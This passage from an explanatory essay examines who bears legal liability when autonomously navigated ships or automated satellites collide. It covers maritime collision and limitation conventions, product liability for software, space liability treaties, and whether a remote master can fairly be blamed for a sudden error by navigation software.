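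An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay changes little for ships, because the duties didn't apply directly to marine equipment even before the amendment.

### Who pays after a collision at sea

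*IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* (Schuler, 2026) lists three legal questions that IMO's earlier review of its treaties left open: the master's legal role, the duties of remote operators, and liability for decisions made by software. The Code deals with parts of the first two and leaves liability to older law.

In most maritime countries outside the United States, collision liability law is based on the Collision Convention of 1910, under which each ship's owner is liable in proportion to that ship's fault. Suppose a freighter and another ship collide, and a court attributes 70% of the fault to the freighter. The other ship's loss is $10 million and the freighter's is $2 million. The freighter's owner owes 70% of the other ship's loss, or $7 million, and can claim back 30% of its own, or $0.6 million, which leaves $6.4 million to pay.

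The owner can usually cap that amount. Under the international convention on limiting maritime claims, the cap depends on the ship's size. For property damage by a freighter of 5,000 gross tonnage, it is roughly $4.5 million, which leaves the other side to bear $1.9 million of the loss that the court attributed to the freighter. The owner loses the cap only if they caused the loss intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably happen. An owner who ignored repeated reports that the cameras missed fishing boats might come close to meeting that test.

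The software supplier has no obvious right to the same cap, which protects owners, operators, salvors and the people they are responsible for. The other ship's owner could therefore sue the supplier for the remaining $1.9 million, but would have to prove negligence, which could be difficult without the logs and training records. The supplier's contract with the freighter's owner probably also limits the supplier's liability, but only towards that owner. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and helps injured people, including seafarers, but not companies with damaged ships.

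The weak point of this system is its reliance on fault, because under the 1910 convention each side bears its own loss if a collision is nobody's fault. The freighter's owner could argue that everyone had tested the network carefully and that nobody could have predicted its mistake. In the English case of The Merchant Prince, in 1892, a ship's steering gear jammed and the ship hit another at anchor. The owners called it an inevitable accident, but they lost because they knew that a new chain in the gear could stretch and hadn't taken precautions. An owner who knows that neural networks can fail on unfamiliar pictures is in much the same position, so the defence should rarely succeed, though the law would be clearer if it didn't depend on this analogy.

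The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a flag state to exercise control over its ships, but the state rarely pays for a collision. Classification societies have less protection from liability. In 2012 France's highest court upheld the liability of the society that had inspected the tanker Erika, which broke up off Brittany in 1999.

Criminal law becomes more complicated when the master works ashore. After a collision on the high seas, only the flag state and the master's own country may prosecute the master. If a Filipino master commands a Panama-flagged ship from a control centre in Norway, Panama and the Philippines could bring a case, but Norway could not, even though the master, the screens and most of the witnesses are there.

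### Who pays after a collision in space

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state is internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need its "authorization and continuing supervision". China's complaint about Starlink at the United Nations therefore concerned the duties of the United States as well as those of SpaceX. Automation doesn't weaken this responsibility. A regulator can't review all of Starlink's manoeuvres, but it can review the threshold that triggers them and require regular reports, as the US Federal Communications Commission does.

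Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, regardless of fault. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars, half of what Canada had claimed. For damage to another object in orbit, the launching state is liable only if it is at fault or if people for whom it is responsible are at fault.

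The convention doesn't define fault, and orbit has no equivalent of COLREG to measure it against. If an automated satellite correctly applies its threshold to a position that another operator misreported, a claim against the satellite's launching state would probably fail. A claim would be stronger if the satellite's operator had ignored warnings or disabled its avoidance system. No court has ruled on the question under the convention.

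Most damage to the International Space Station would not lead to claims under the convention, because the partner countries have agreed to waive most claims against one another for damage during station operations. When Nauka's thrusters turned the station, the partners therefore had little reason to argue over who should pay. The waiver makes cooperation easier, but it also removes one financial incentive to prevent such faults, so prevention depends more on joint safety reviews.

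### Can a master ashore answer for a decision made in seconds?

The MASS Code makes the master responsible for safe operation "at all times", whatever the mode of operation. This gives one person clear authority to refuse to sail, slow down or stop using a system that seems unreliable. Without such a person, the owner, the supplier and the control centre could each blame the others.

The master of a conventional ship remains responsible while asleep, but a qualified officer is on watch. That officer makes the immediate decisions, can lose a licence over them and can explain them to an investigator. Software can't take over that part of the officer's role. Before adopting the Code, IMO's committee agreed that separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks were unnecessary "at this stage". The Code therefore also doesn't settle how responsibility passes from the master to a remote operator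 on watch.

Suppose the freighter meets another ship in a channel. Both are doing 12 knots on opposite courses 300 metres apart. When the ships are about 1.1 kilometres apart, the freighter suddenly turns 30 degrees towards the other ship, and they collide 97 seconds later. Captains in the earlier survey said they need an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand an emergency, so the master would have little more than half that time. Even a master already at the desk would have to notice the turn, take control and wait for the ship to respond, so it would be unfair to hold the master personally at fault.

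It would be fair to hold the master responsible for earlier decisions. If the master had hours to decide and approved a route through a crowded channel despite two unexplained turns that week, the collision followed from that decision. A clear alert 15 minutes before a collision also gives a competent master time to act, if no other ship needs attention. A court should therefore ask what the master knew, how much time they had and whether the override worked.

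The Code gives masters some protection because it provides that they should have enough time, before taking command, to become familiar with the ship and its situation. If a master took over ten ships at the start of a shift and needed ten minutes for each, the handover would take 100 minutes. A company that allows only 15 minutes has no good basis for blaming the master if something later goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact.

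The owner is the better party to hold liable for errors that no person could have stopped. Under oil pollution law, tanker owners pay for spills without proof of fault, up to a limit, and have to carry insurance for it. A similar rule for autonomous ships would compensate victims even if nobody could explain what the network did, and the owner could then recover the money from the supplier. It would also give insurers a reason to examine the software before the ship sails. The master would still be responsible for the decisions a master can make.
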